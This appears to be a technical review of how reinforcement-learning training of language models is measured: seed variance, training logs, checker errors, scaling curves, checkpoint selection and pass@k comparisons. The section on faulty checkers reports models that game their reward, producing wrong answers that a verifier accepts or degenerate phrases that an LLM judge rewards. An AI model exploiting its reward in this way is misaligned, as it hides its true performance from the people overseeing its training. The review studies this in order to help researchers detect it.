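The standard deviation is 4.4 points, and the gap between the best and worst runs is larger than any effect of training data or method that the project had measured. Kirouane and Petrocheilos withdrew five conclusions they had drawn from single runs. They calculated that confirming their largest effect, 6.3 points, with 90% power would take about 11 seeds per method, and that confirming an effect of 3.2 points would take about 40. These estimates are uncertain because three runs are compatible with a true standard deviation anywhere from 2.3 to 27.7 points, so the larger effect might need anywhere from 3 to 400 seeds.

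RL runs have looked much steadier. *Bringing Value Models Back* (Shan, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model with GRPO three times and averaged its scores on six mathematics benchmarks, with 16 answers per question. The averages were 50.2, 50.2 and 49.5, a standard deviation of 0.4 points. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (Zheng, Chambon and colleagues, 2026) trained models to write programs under rewards that tested speed more or less strictly, and repeated three of these versions with three seeds each at two model sizes. With 32 billion parameters, the solve rate was 61.7% under a lenient reward and 61.6% under the strictest, with standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.2 points. With 7 billion, the spread was about 0.7 to 1.0 points.

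Three runs give only a poor estimate of spread, but the difference in spread here is too large to dismiss. The 95% interval for the standard deviation of Shan's GRPO average is about 0.2 to 2.5 points, which barely overlaps the interval for the Greek model.

### Why the spreads differ

Total size does not explain the contrast, since the noisy model is the largest of the four. The number of parameters in use at a time might explain it, because the Greek model uses only 4 billion and Zheng's smaller model was noisier than the larger one. But Shan's model has only 8 billion parameters and was very steady. Kirouane and Petrocheilos leave open whether the mixture-of-experts design makes training less predictable.

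Averaging over benchmarks explains some of it. Shan's three GRPO runs ranged from 24.2% to 26.5% on AIME 2024 and from 42.1% to 44.2% on Minerva, another mathematics benchmark, but these differences partly cancelled in the six-benchmark average. Some of the differences may not come from training. If the average of $p(1-p)$ is about 0.07, as for R1-Distill-1.5B, then sampling 16 answers to each of 30 questions gives a standard error from decoding of 1.2 points. The standard deviation of Shan's three AIME scores is also 1.2 points, so decoding noise alone could explain their spread.

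The size of the test set does not explain the Greek result. All three models answered the same questions, so the choice of questions cannot account for the differences in their scores. With 1,000 questions, independent random variation in the answers would give the scores a standard deviation of at most 1.6 points.

The scoring is a more likely cause. If mathematics, common sense and logic count equally in the average, the drop in the logic score accounts for about 6.5 of the 7.6 points that the bad run lost. The logic score is an average over questions whose correct answers are "true", "false" and "unknown". In one case, changing the seed cut a model's accuracy on the "true" questions from 84.7% to 17.3%, because it answered "unknown" instead. A change in how a model answers one type of question could therefore move the overall score by more than 7 points without much change in reasoning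 ability.

RL may also reduce this kind of failure, because a response in the wrong format usually earns no reward. When Kirouane and Petrocheilos later applied RL to their Greek model, the share of responses without the requested final line fell from 24% to 2.5%. They did not report whether RL also made the scores more consistent between seeds, so this explanation remains untested. We cannot test it by comparing the studies, because they differ in training method, model, task and scoring.

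A model's accuracy can be steady across seeds while other aspects of its behavior vary. Zheng's 32-billion-parameter models had almost the same solve rate from seed to seed, but on hard problems the share of programs with wrong answers or crashes varied with a standard deviation of up to 3.3 points. The Greek models, by contrast, had unstable accuracy, but all three almost always reasoned in Greek, and their typical reasoning length stayed between 132 and 152 words.

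### Are three runs enough?

Three runs per method can reliably detect only a difference of about 3.1 standard deviations. In points, that means:

| Result | Standard deviation between seeds | Smallest difference that three runs reliably detect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kirouane and Petrocheilos, average score | 4.4 | 13.6 |
| Shan and colleagues, GRPO on AIME 2024 | 1.2 | 3.8 |
| Shan and colleagues, GRPO on six benchmarks | 0.4 | 1.2 |
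| Zheng and colleagues, 7 billion parameters | up to 1.0 | 3.1 |
| Zheng and colleagues, 32 billion parameters | up to 0.5 | 1.6 |

Three runs were enough to support the main finding of Zheng and colleagues. On hard problems, 17.3% of programs exceeded the time or memory limit after training with a lenient reward, compared with 8.7% after training with the strictest one. This 8.6-point gap is many times larger than the standard deviations, which were 1.3 and 0.9 points respectively.

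The evidence for the new method in Shan's paper is weaker. The method scored 51.9 in its only run, while the strongest baseline, VC-PPO, averaged 50.9 over three runs. Based on the spread of the baseline runs, that one-point lead is about 2.2 standard errors, and the threshold for significance with so few runs is about 2.8. The paper nevertheless describes the method as "clearly distinguished" from the baselines. The baseline results also show how a single run can mislead. VC-PPO led GRPO by 0.2 points in the first run of each, but by 0.9 over three runs.

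If one run in ten collapsed as the second Greek run did, a set of three runs would include no collapse 73% of the time. None of Shan's six baseline runs or Zheng's 18 repeated runs collapsed this way, but even pooled, these 24 runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 12%.

Repeating runs enough times to compare methods reliably takes a lot of compute. Each of Zheng's 32-billion-parameter runs took about 44 hours on 256 processors, or 11,000 processor-hours, while a 7-billion-parameter run took about 600 processor-hours. Detecting a difference of one standard deviation requires 16 runs per method, which would take about 180,000 processor-hours for each method at 32 billion parameters.

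## What should be recorded on the training set?

Repeating a training run is expensive, so researchers need to learn as much as they can from each one. Under Ma and colleagues' MAYE scheme, researchers record three groups of measurements throughout the run: accuracy and response length on the training questions, accuracy on validation and test questions, and *reflection metrics*, which count responses in which the model seems to check or revise its reasoning. Every curve should be the mean of three independent runs, a number Ma and colleagues chose to balance cost and stability.

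They tried the scheme on two 7-billion-parameter vision-language models, Qwen2-VL-Instruct and Qwen2.5-VL-Instruct. In the larger dataset, mm_math5k, the text contains most of the information and the image only supports it. In the smaller one, geometry3k, the model has to read key facts from the figure. They ran each combination of model and dataset three times, for 12 runs in total.

The training algorithm was Reinforce++. Like GRPO, it has no value model, but it does not need a group of responses to the same question. The model answered each question once per round. The reward combined the usual check of the final answer with a penalty for non-English characters. Each run used eight H800 GPUs, one to generate responses and seven to train. Each training GPU handled 128 questions, which gives the 896 responses per generation step.

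### Accuracy over an epoch

The program counts correct responses in every batch and logs their share once per epoch. This takes almost no extra compute, because training needs the responses anyway. Averaging over an epoch also reduces noise. An epoch of mm_math5k has 4,480 responses, so the standard error is at most 0.75 percentage points if the responses are independent, compared with 1.7 points for a single batch.

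But the policy changes during the epoch. On mm_math5k, 32 updates follow each of the five generation steps, so the policy that answers the last batch has had 128 more updates than the one that answered the first. If accuracy starts at 30% and rises by 2 points per generation step, the five batches score 30%, 32%, 34%, 36% and 38%. The logged average is then 34%, although the policy would score about 40% by the end of the epoch. On geometry3k, which has two generation steps per epoch, the same rate of improvement would give a logged average of 31% and an accuracy of about 34% at the end of the epoch. If accuracy is falling, the logged average is too high and a collapse appears late in the log. Logging every batch and smoothing the curve afterwards avoids the problem.

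Training accuracy also rises when a model memorizes answers. During the first epoch, the model answers each question before training on it, so its accuracy is close to what a test on new questions would show. By the thirtieth epoch, it has trained on most of the questions many times. Ma and colleagues therefore use training accuracy only to monitor training, and judge performance on held-out questions.

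Filtering the training questions makes the training accuracy curve harder to read. ScaleRL, the training recipe in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), permanently drops any question the model has solved at least 90% of the time. The remaining questions are harder, so average accuracy on them can fall while the model improves. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues measured progress on a fixed set of 1,000 held-out questions instead.

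A typical training curve rises and then levels off. Ma and colleagues use this plateau to decide when to stop, but it is not always reliable. Their learning rate shrank towards the end of each run, which would flatten the curve even if the model could still learn. A plateau can also come too late. In Khatri and colleagues' small-batch runs, scores on outside benchmarks stagnated early while accuracy on held-out questions from the training source was still improving.

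Training accuracy rose consistently in all four of Ma and colleagues' experiments. This shows that the training code worked, but not how much of the gain carried over to new questions.

### Response length

The scheme also records average response length at every generation step. Length depended on the model, the dataset and the random seed, and the three runs of an experiment could diverge late in training. Qwen2.5-VL's responses grew steadily longer on mm_math5k, but in two of the four experiments responses became shorter while accuracy improved. Longer responses are therefore not a reliable sign of better reasoning, and growth in a single run may only reflect the seed.

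The average can also hide responses cut off at the length limit (2,048 tokens in these experiments), which usually earn no reward. In Khatri and colleagues' runs with batches of 768 responses, training typically became unstable when 10% to 15% of responses were cut off, and it did not recover without intervention. In their stable runs with an 8-billion-parameter model, the share of responses cut off stayed below 5% for over 90% of training. They recommend monitoring this share closely.

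### Choosing the horizontal axis

Ma and colleagues generally prefer generation steps as the horizontal axis, because generating responses usually takes longer than updating the weights. For accuracy they recommend epochs, which are easier to interpret and allow comparisons with supervised fine-tuning. However, an epoch can stand for very different amounts of training:

| One epoch contains | mm_math5k | geometry3k | Khatri and colleagues |
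| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Generation steps | 5 | 2 | does not apply (continuous generation) |
| Weight updates | 160 | 64 | about 1,000 |
| Responses | 4,480 | 1,792 | about 800,000 |

At epoch 30, a model trained on mm_math5k has received 4,800 updates and one trained on geometry3k has received 1,920. If the first model's curve looks steeper, it may be because that model received more updates per epoch.

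The best axis depends on what the reader wants to learn. Epochs show how often the model has seen each training question, which matters for memorisation. Generation steps show how much experience the model has collected, if every step has the same number of responses. Gradient steps help locate the update at which a run failed.

Compute, usually measured in GPU-hours, includes the extra processing that longer responses require, but it also depends on hardware and software. Khatri and colleagues compared training that alternated between generation and updates with training that ran both continuously side by side. Both reached similar final accuracy, but the continuous version got there with much less compute, largely because fewer processors stood idle. A method can therefore look more efficient when plotted against compute without learning more from each response. Logging all four quantities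 at every evaluation takes little effort and lets readers redraw the curve against whichever one they need.

### Entropy, divergence and gradient norm

The MAYE scheme does not record how the policy's probabilities change, although many other projects do. A common measure is *entropy*, which shows how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens:

$$H = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j$$

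Three tokens with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 have an entropy of 0.90. If training sharpens the probabilities to 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, entropy falls to 0.59. At very low entropy, all responses to a question are nearly the same and earn the same reward, so they provide no learning signal for GRPO.

It is less clear whether entropy predicts performance. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) describes an earlier finding that reward $R$ and entropy $H$ are related by $R = -a\,e^{H} + b$, where $a$ and $b$ are positive constants fitted to the data. Reward would then rise as entropy falls, up to a maximum of $b - a$ at zero entropy. Later results do not support this as a general rule. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that performance could keep improving without entropy falling, and that the relationship depended heavily on the task.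 Khatri and colleagues compared batch sizes of 768 and 2,048. Entropy followed nearly the same path in both runs, but the larger batch gave much better benchmark scores throughout.

Rising entropy can also be a bad sign. *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics* (2026) defines a collapse as reward falling by more than half within 50 gradient steps and staying that low for at least 10 steps. Entropy grew in the runs that collapsed. Suppressing the tokens most likely to increase entropy made training more stable, while suppressing those most likely to reduce it made the collapse happen earlier.

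Projects also log the *KL divergence* from the starting model, which measures how much training has changed the model's token probabilities. It is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over tokens that the trained model generates, where $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ are the trained and starting models' probabilities. For the three-token example it is 0.09. Ma and colleagues' code already calculates it because their training objective includes a small penalty on it. The *gradient norm*, the overall size of the gradient, shows how strongly a batch pushes the weights to change.

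*Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows why these measures need to appear as curves. At step 20 of one run, a single huge update moved the policy far from its starting point. After that, all four responses to each question were nearly identical, and the gradient norm fell from about 0.15 to 0.003. The penalty then slowly pulled the policy back, and the KL term fell from 0.74 to 0.055, the lowest final value of the project's five runs. Final entropy was also normal, so the failed run would have looked healthy in a table of final KL and entropy values.

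Another useful measure is the mismatch between the program that generates responses and the training program that calculates updates, which can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token even with identical weights. If the training program gives a token a probability of 0.33 and the generating program gives it 0.30, the ratio is 1.1. *Probing RLVR Training Instability through the Lens of Objective-Level Hacking* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tracks the standard deviation of this ratio over all tokens in a step. In a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, the standard deviation grew during training, although the two programs synchronised their weights at every step. Correcting the updates for the mismatch slowed this growth and improved validation scores.

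The effect can be large. When Khatri and colleagues used more precise arithmetic in the last layer of both programs, the estimated accuracy ceiling of their early recipe rose from 52% to 61%. With the final ScaleRL recipe, the change made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model.

These measures help explain a failure, but they may not give enough warning to prevent one. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) found that language models asked to forecast training curves did not reliably identify failing runs in advance. Models trained specifically to forecast reward did worse than a baseline that assumed reward would stay at its last value.

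### When the checker is wrong

A training log records how often the checker accepted a response, which can differ from how often the response was correct. *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's handbook (Verma, 2026), mentions a run in which reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of such errors. Let $\rho^+$ be the share of wrong responses that the checker accepts and $\rho^-$ the share of correct responses that it rejects. Then

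$$\text{logged accuracy} = \rho^+ + (1-\rho^+-\rho^-)\times\text{true accuracy}$$

If $\rho^+$ is 10% and $\rho^-$ is 20%, a rise in true accuracy from 40% to 60% appears in the log as a rise from 38% to 52%. With constant error rates, the curve has the right direction but the wrong size. The danger is that the model learns to produce wrong answers that the checker accepts, as in this invented example:

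| | Early in training | Later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong responses accepted | 10% | 60% |
| Correct responses rejected | 20% | 20% |
| True accuracy | 40% | 20% |
| Logged accuracy | 38% | 64% |

Models have exploited checker errors in real training runs. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, the checker wrongly rewarded responses containing the word "python", and true accuracy ended at 0.6% instead of 85.6%. In another, a language model judged the responses, and 94% of the trained model's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:". Errors that the model cannot exploit do less damage. In one study, faulty program tests raised the training reward by 8.4 points but held-out accuracy by only 0.2.

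Random reward errors mostly slow learning. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write short programs and inverted every reward in randomly chosen groups. Inverting a group's rewards reverses its advantages, so inverting groups with probability $p$ multiplies the average advantage by $1-2p$. At 20%, the average advantage keeps its direction and 60% of its size. The resulting model scored within one point of the model trained with correct rewards, although the 95% interval included a loss of up to 2.9 points. The training log, however, would have shown a true score of 0.89 as about 0.73.

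The title's conclusion does not hold for every imperfect checker. When Plesner and colleagues replaced the program tests with a language model that predicted the test results, the best score fell from 0.90 to 0.87 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and to 0.70 with a 4-billion-parameter one. They trained only once with each judge, but the drop with the smaller judge is large. They could measure these losses because they always evaluated the trained models with the real tests.

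Checkers differ in whether they more often reject correct answers or accept wrong ones. On MATH-500, a rule-based checker in one study rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model used as a checker rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Ma and colleagues used only questions with numerical answers to make the reward harder to exploit, but their scheme does not measure the checker's errors. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates on the model's own responses at the start and end of training, because the rates may change as the model changes. They also recommend plotting a more trustworthy score beside the training reward, and advise against using entropy as a sign that training is going well.

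### Performance against compute

Khatri and colleagues wanted to predict the result of a long run from its early part. They fitted this curve to accuracy on their 1,000 held-out questions, measured every 100 steps with 16 answers per question:

$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $R_C$ is accuracy after $C$ GPU-hours, $R_0$ is the starting accuracy, and $A$ is the ceiling that accuracy approaches with unlimited compute. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute needed for half the total gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises.

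These values distinguish a method that learns quickly from one that eventually learns more. With a batch size of 768, ScaleRL had a ceiling of 0.610 and reached half its gain after about 2,500 GPU-hours. With a batch size of 2,048, the ceiling was 0.645, but reaching half the gain took 10,900 GPU-hours. According to the fitted curves, at 8,000 GPU-hours the smaller-batch run has made 90% of its total gain and the larger-batch run 37%. A comparison at that point would favour the smaller batch, although the larger one ends higher.

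The main test trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 GPU-hours. The curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely matched the rest of the run. A power law, the usual choice for predicting pretraining performance, wrongly implied that accuracy would eventually reach 100%.

This result shows that training remained stable and levelled off as expected, but it does not show that the ceiling can be found early in a run. The fitted curve had reached 93% of its total gain at 50,000 hours and 98% at 100,000, so it predicted a further rise of at most about 3 percentage points, and a forecast of no change would have been nearly as accurate.

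The ceiling is also uncertain, since it varied by up to 0.015 in either direction across three repeated runs. Khatri and colleagues therefore treat differences within 0.02 as too small to count. When they removed ScaleRL's components one at a time, nearly all the ceilings stayed within that margin. The components mainly changed how quickly the model approached its ceiling.

Shorter runs often cannot reveal a ceiling. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that most of its runs covered only the early part of the curve, so it fitted a local slope instead. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared Khatri's curve with a formula with no ceiling, in which accuracy rises by the same amount each time compute doubles. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics alone and on mathematics with some programming. Up to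 step 200, both formulas fitted almost equally well. When they continued to step 350, nearly doubling the compute, the mathematics run followed the formula without a ceiling more closely, while the mixed run levelled off. Predictions were reliable for mathematics and for the average over benchmarks, but much less so for programming and planning.

Neither formula describes a run that collapses. *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) could not fit Khatri's curve to its unstable runs, so it used each run's best score instead, either from the whole run or from before the collapse. Reporting the best score hides the collapse, a problem Machado and colleagues warned about in Atari evaluation.

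## How should accuracy on validation and test sets be measured?

For the held-out part of the MAYE scheme, Ma and colleagues tracked accuracy on the validation and test sets throughout training, using three decoding settings:

| Measure | Temperature | Top-p | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| pass@8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | Estimates the most the model can solve when it gets several attempts |
| pass@1 | 0.6 | 1.0 | Measures normal performance, especially for models that write long reasoning and might otherwise repeat themselves endlessly |
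| pass@1 | 0.01 | 0.001 | Measures normal performance for models with short responses, by nearly always picking the most likely token |

For each setting they report the mean accuracy over all epochs and the maximum at any epoch, and average both over the repeated runs.

Pass@8 uses a higher temperature than either pass@1 setting, so the gap between pass@8 and pass@1 reflects both the benefit of extra attempts and the effect of temperature. Reporting the average success rate of the same eight answers, which estimates pass@1 at temperature 1.0, would separate the two effects.

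### What training achieved

Ma and colleagues' test results at two of the settings were:

| Test accuracy (%) | Untrained | RL, mean over epochs | RL, maximum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2-VL, mm_math5k, pass@8 | 29.0 | 35.2 | 42.7 |
| Qwen2-VL, mm_math5k, pass@1 at 0.6 | 11.0 | 14.1 | 19.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, mm_math5k, pass@8 | 54.0 | 54.6 | 61.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, mm_math5k, pass@1 at 0.6 | 28.0 | 29.0 | 35.2 |
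| Qwen2-VL, geometry3k, pass@8 | 46.6 | 58.0 | 62.1 |
| Qwen2-VL, geometry3k, pass@1 at 0.6 | 20.3 | 30.3 | 34.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, geometry3k, pass@8 | 69.4 | 69.3 | 71.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, geometry3k, pass@1 at 0.6 | 38.6 | 41.5 | 44.6 |

Ma and colleagues' claim that RL beat the untrained model in every setting is true of the maximum but not of the mean. Counting the validation sets and the third decoding setting, the RL mean is lower in four of the 24 comparisons, all involving Qwen2.5-VL, the stronger model. On the geometry3k validation set, its mean pass@8 fell from 63.0% to 60.8% and its mean pass@1 at temperature 0.01 fell from 35.3% to 34.6%. The other two drops, from 65.0% to 64.8% and from 69.4% to 69.3%, are too small to be meaningful.

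The paper's headline result is that RL multiplied accuracy by an average of 1.35 on mm_math5k and 1.36 on geometry3k, but these figures match the averages for Qwen2-VL alone. The same calculation for Qwen2.5-VL gives 1.07 and 1.02. RL clearly helped Qwen2-VL, the weaker model, while Qwen2.5-VL gained a little in pass@1 and almost nothing in pass@8.

Ma and colleagues compared RL with SFT only on mm_math5k, the dataset that comes with worked textbook solutions. RL had the higher mean and the higher maximum in all 12 comparisons. On the test problems, which came from a different benchmark, SFT's mean accuracy was lower than the untrained model's in all six comparisons, although the paper says that SFT fell below it "occasionally". At temperature 0.01, for example, Qwen2.5-VL answered 28.0% correctly before training, and averaged 31.8% during RL and 15.0% during SFT.

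This is good evidence that SFT on these solutions harmed the models. Too much training cannot be the whole explanation, because even the best SFT epoch reached only 20.0% at that setting. The evidence about SFT in general is weaker, because the SFT runs used one set of solutions and one learning rate schedule, with a peak rate twice as high as for RL, and the paper describes no search for better settings. All 12 SFT maxima are whole numbers, which would be very unlikely for averages over three runs on sets of 100 questions, so the SFT figures may come from a single run.

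### Why the best epoch misleads

Like the best-of-training scores reported on Atari, the maximum over epochs is too high on average. Suppose the average of $p(1-p)$ over the questions is 0.07, the value estimated earlier for R1-Distill-1.5B on AIME. With one answer to each of 100 questions, the standard deviation from decoding is $\sqrt{0.07/100}$, or 2.6 percentage points. If decoding noise is independent between epochs, which is reasonable because the model samples new answers each time, the highest of 30 evaluations will on average be 2.04 standard deviations too high, or about 5 points. Averaging the maxima of three runs does not reduce this bias, since each maximum is too high by the same expected amount.

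Qwen2.5-VL's results on mm_math5k fit this pattern closely. If its true accuracy at temperature 0.6 had been 29.0%, its mean, at every epoch, its expected maximum would have been about 34.4%, close to the 35.2% it reached. Most of its apparent 7-point gain over the untrained model could therefore be luck. The comparison is also unequal, because the untrained model was apparently evaluated only once. The best of 30 evaluations of the untrained model would have been expected to reach about 33.4%.

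Decoding noise does not explain the whole gap between the maximum and the mean. At temperature 0.01, where the model's choices are almost fixed, the maximum (38.3%) was still well above the mean (31.8%). Some of that difference may be real improvement late in training, but some may be another kind of luck, because a small weight update can change the most likely token and turn a wrong answer into a right one without making the model better at mathematics.

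Larger test sets reduce the problem. On the 601 test questions of geometry3k, the same calculation for 50 epochs gives a bias of about 2.4 points.

Plesner and colleagues report both the best and the final score of each run on 90 validation problems, and one of their comparisons reverses depending on which score is used. They trained GLM4 9B with correct rewards and with rewards inverted in a tenth of the groups. Correct rewards gave a slightly higher best score (0.905 to 0.900) but a lower final score (0.884 to 0.895). They warn that runs of different lengths have unequal chances of reaching a high peak, and they acknowledge that they had no untouched test set.

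The final score is not always a fair summary either. Their Llama 3.1 8B model peaked at 0.658 early in training and ended at 0.505, a drop far too large to be due to chance. Someone who wanted to use that model would have stopped training early. The mean over epochs avoids the selection bias, but it includes the early epochs, when the model has hardly learned anything. If accuracy rose steadily from 28% to 38%, the mean would be 33%.

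The remedy is to choose the checkpoint on the validation set and evaluate it once on the test set, because luck on one set of questions does not carry over to another. A small validation set makes the choice less reliable but does not bias the test score. With several runs, researchers can do this for each run and average the test scores. In *Beyond Pass@k*, for example, Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) chose each model's checkpoint on validation questions similar to the training set and evaluated it on a different kind of question. Ma and colleagues had validation sets but took the maximum score on each set separately.

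### Does a held-out set still reveal enough?

Even an unbiased test score says little if the test questions closely resemble the training questions. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, propose a check for this called the *Oracle Performance Gap* (OPG). They train one model on the training set as usual and another, the "oracle", directly on the test set. Both then take the test:

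$$\text{OPG} = \frac{P_{\text{oracle}} - P_{\text{train}}}{P_{\text{oracle}}}$$

Here $P_{\text{oracle}}$ and $P_{\text{train}}$ are the pass@1 of the oracle and the ordinary model on the test set. If these are 80% and 60%, the gap is 25%.

They trained two Qwen2.5 models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, on three mathematics benchmarks and on HeadQA, a set of healthcare questions. The results for the larger model were:

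| Accuracy (%) | MATH | GSM8K | DeepScaler | HeadQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained | 68.8 | 88.4 | 35.7 | 52.2 |
| RL on training set | 74.0 | 91.7 | 42.4 | 75.2 |
| RL on test set | 74.0 | 91.9 | 42.6 | 75.6 |
| **OPG for RL** | −0.05 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| SFT on training set, with worked solutions | 42.0 | 75.4 | 23.5 | 35.5 |
| SFT on test set | 64.2 | 79.0 | 36.8 | 52.2 |
| **OPG for SFT** | 34.6 | 4.7 | 36.0 | 32.0 |

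Across both model sizes, the gap ranged from −0.8% to 1.1% for RL and from 5% to 36% for SFT. Chen, Zhang and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks can no longer measure progress in RL, because a model trained with RL gains almost nothing from having seen the test set.

Another explanation is that RL overfits little. A reward indicates only whether the model's own response was right, which gives the model much less to memorise than a written solution does. If so, the ordinary model matches the oracle because neither memorised much, and the test score is a fair measure of performance on new questions of the same kind. The oracle is also not an upper bound, despite its name. The 7-billion-parameter model still got 26% of the MATH test questions wrong after training on them, so a better method could score higher.

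*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) provides some independent support for this explanation. Wang and Heckel trained models by RL on half of the MATH-500 questions without giving them the answers, rewarding each response that agreed with the majority. The models then scored almost the same on that half as on the other. This is a milder test than Chen and Zhang's because the models could not memorise answers they never received.

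Longer training can still produce overfitting. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the MATH training set for 20 epochs. From epoch 5 on, its success rate on the training questions rose from 69% to 77%, while validation accuracy stayed at about 72%. A near-zero gap may therefore depend on how long the oracle trains.

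The contrast with SFT is less informative than it looks, because the SFT figures compare an ordinary model trained on worked solutions with an oracle trained on plain question-and-answer pairs from the test set. If both models were trained on question-and-answer pairs, the gaps would be 57% to 81%. SFT also damaged these models, so that in most cases even the oracle did worse than the untrained model. On HeadQA, the SFT oracle's reported scores match the untrained model's to two decimal places at both model sizes, which suggests an error in the table.

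### Harder, more distant and altered questions

Chen, Zhang and colleagues also ran three tests meant to reveal weaknesses that an average score hides.

For the difficulty test, they divided MATH into five levels, trained one model on each level and tested every model on all five. The models' overall averages were nearly identical. But the harder the level, the further the model trained on it led the other four on that level, and models trained on easy problems did poorly on hard ones. Memorisation could explain some of that lead, because the tests used each level's training problems. In a follow-up with equal numbers of test problems from each level, training on the hardest levels gave the best average. That experiment has the selection problem described above, because they picked each model's checkpoint by its score on the same test set. The advice to report results by difficulty does not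 depend on the follow-up.

The distribution test measured what happens as questions become less like the training set. The team took about 45,000 problems, used a language model to place similar ones close together, and trained on 2,000 from one region. It then drew five test sets of 80 problems at increasing distances:

| Gain over the untrained model (points) | Closest | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Farthest |
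| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 billion parameters | +2.25 | +1.25 | 0.00 | −1.00 | −3.75 |
| 7 billion parameters | +7.25 | +6.50 | +5.00 | +1.25 | −2.50 |

The steady decline in both models is fairly convincing evidence that the benefit of RL shrinks with distance. It is less certain that training harms performance on distant questions. A loss of 2.5 points on 80 questions amounts to two questions, and the question-sampling error in that difference is nearly 2 points, even if the two models' success rates have a correlation of 0.9.

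In the counterfactual test, the team changed a mathematical rule and stated the new rule in the problem, for example that addition and subtraction come before multiplication and division. The 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 74.8% on ordinary problems to 41.2% on altered ones, and the smaller model's fell from 64.2% to 36.0%. In the example the team analysed, the model ignored the new rule and used the usual order. Three doctoral students checked 50 altered problems and found about 95% of them solvable, so faulty problems explain little of the drop. But the published comparison leaves out the models' scores before RL training, so readers cannot tell whether RL caused this weakness, reduced it or left it unchanged.

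### Giving both models the same number of attempts

A fair test also requires equal conditions for the trained model and its baseline. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, note that papers repeatedly report pass@$k$ for the RL-trained model but give the base model fewer attempts. They ask for *budget parity*, which means giving both models the same number of attempts and disclosing their decoding settings. They also ask papers to plot accuracy against $k$ instead of reporting a single point.

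A simple invented example shows why the whole curve matters. A base model solves each of ten questions 10% of the time. After training, it solves seven of them 60% of the time and the other three never:

| Attempts per question | Base model | Trained model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 42% |
| 4 | 34% | 68% |
| 16 | 81% | 70% |
| 64 | 99.9% | 70% |

Comparing the trained model's pass@4 with the base model's pass@1 would show a gain of 58 points, but the gain is 34 points when both models get four attempts. When both get 16, the base model is ahead. Someone who needs one reliable answer should prefer the trained model, but the base model might be better for someone who can check many answers automatically.

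### Base models that catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found such crossings in real models. They compared RL-trained models with their starting models in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, using the same prompts, temperature (0.6), top-p (0.95) and length limit. The RL-trained models scored higher at small $k$, but the starting models overtook them as $k$ rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its RL-trained version by about 9 points at $k = 128$.

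The curves also crossed in the visual experiment, which trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on Geometry3K. Ma and colleagues used nearly the same combination of model and dataset in one of their experiments. Their results for this model are consistent with an early stage of the same pattern, since RL raised pass@1 on the test set by 1 to 3 points and left pass@8 unchanged.

Yue and colleagues conclude that RL makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, without teaching it new ways of reasoning, and that it reduces the range of problems the model can solve. They offer several further pieces of evidence:

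- On AIME 2024, the problems that the RL-trained model solved were almost a subset of those the base model solved.
- The base model gave high probability to the RL-trained model's solutions, although this analysis covered only two problems.
- During one training run, pass@1 on the training set rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell.
- A model trained by imitating a stronger model's solutions beat its base model at every $k$, so the method can detect an expansion when there is one.

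Less random output is only part of the cause. When Yue and colleagues raised the RL-trained model's temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's, its curve improved slightly but still ended below the base model's.

Models can differ in how familiar they are with a task even when prompts and sampling are the same. Yue and colleagues gave the base models no worked examples, and these models often produced badly formatted or meaningless responses. Some of the RL-trained models' lead at $k = 1$ may therefore come from learning how to present an answer. Wang and Heckel tried to remove this advantage by giving every model a short round of RL before the test, first on a single question with a known answer and then on the benchmark's questions without answers. In published scores, fine-tuned versions of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model led the base model by 27 points on average.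 After the extra training, the lead almost vanished, though models that had learned from a stronger model's solutions kept an advantage. Because the extra training was itself RL, this result suggests that a small amount of RL, with hardly any labelled data, can produce most of the gain credited to longer training.

### Does a high pass@k measure reasoning?

One reply to Yue and colleagues is that a model given hundreds of attempts can reach the correct answer by guessing. Dragoi and colleagues give the example of a set of probability problems with only 30 different answers. Guessing at random among those answers would give a pass@128 of 98.7%. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and guessing at random among them would still give a pass@1024 of 64%.

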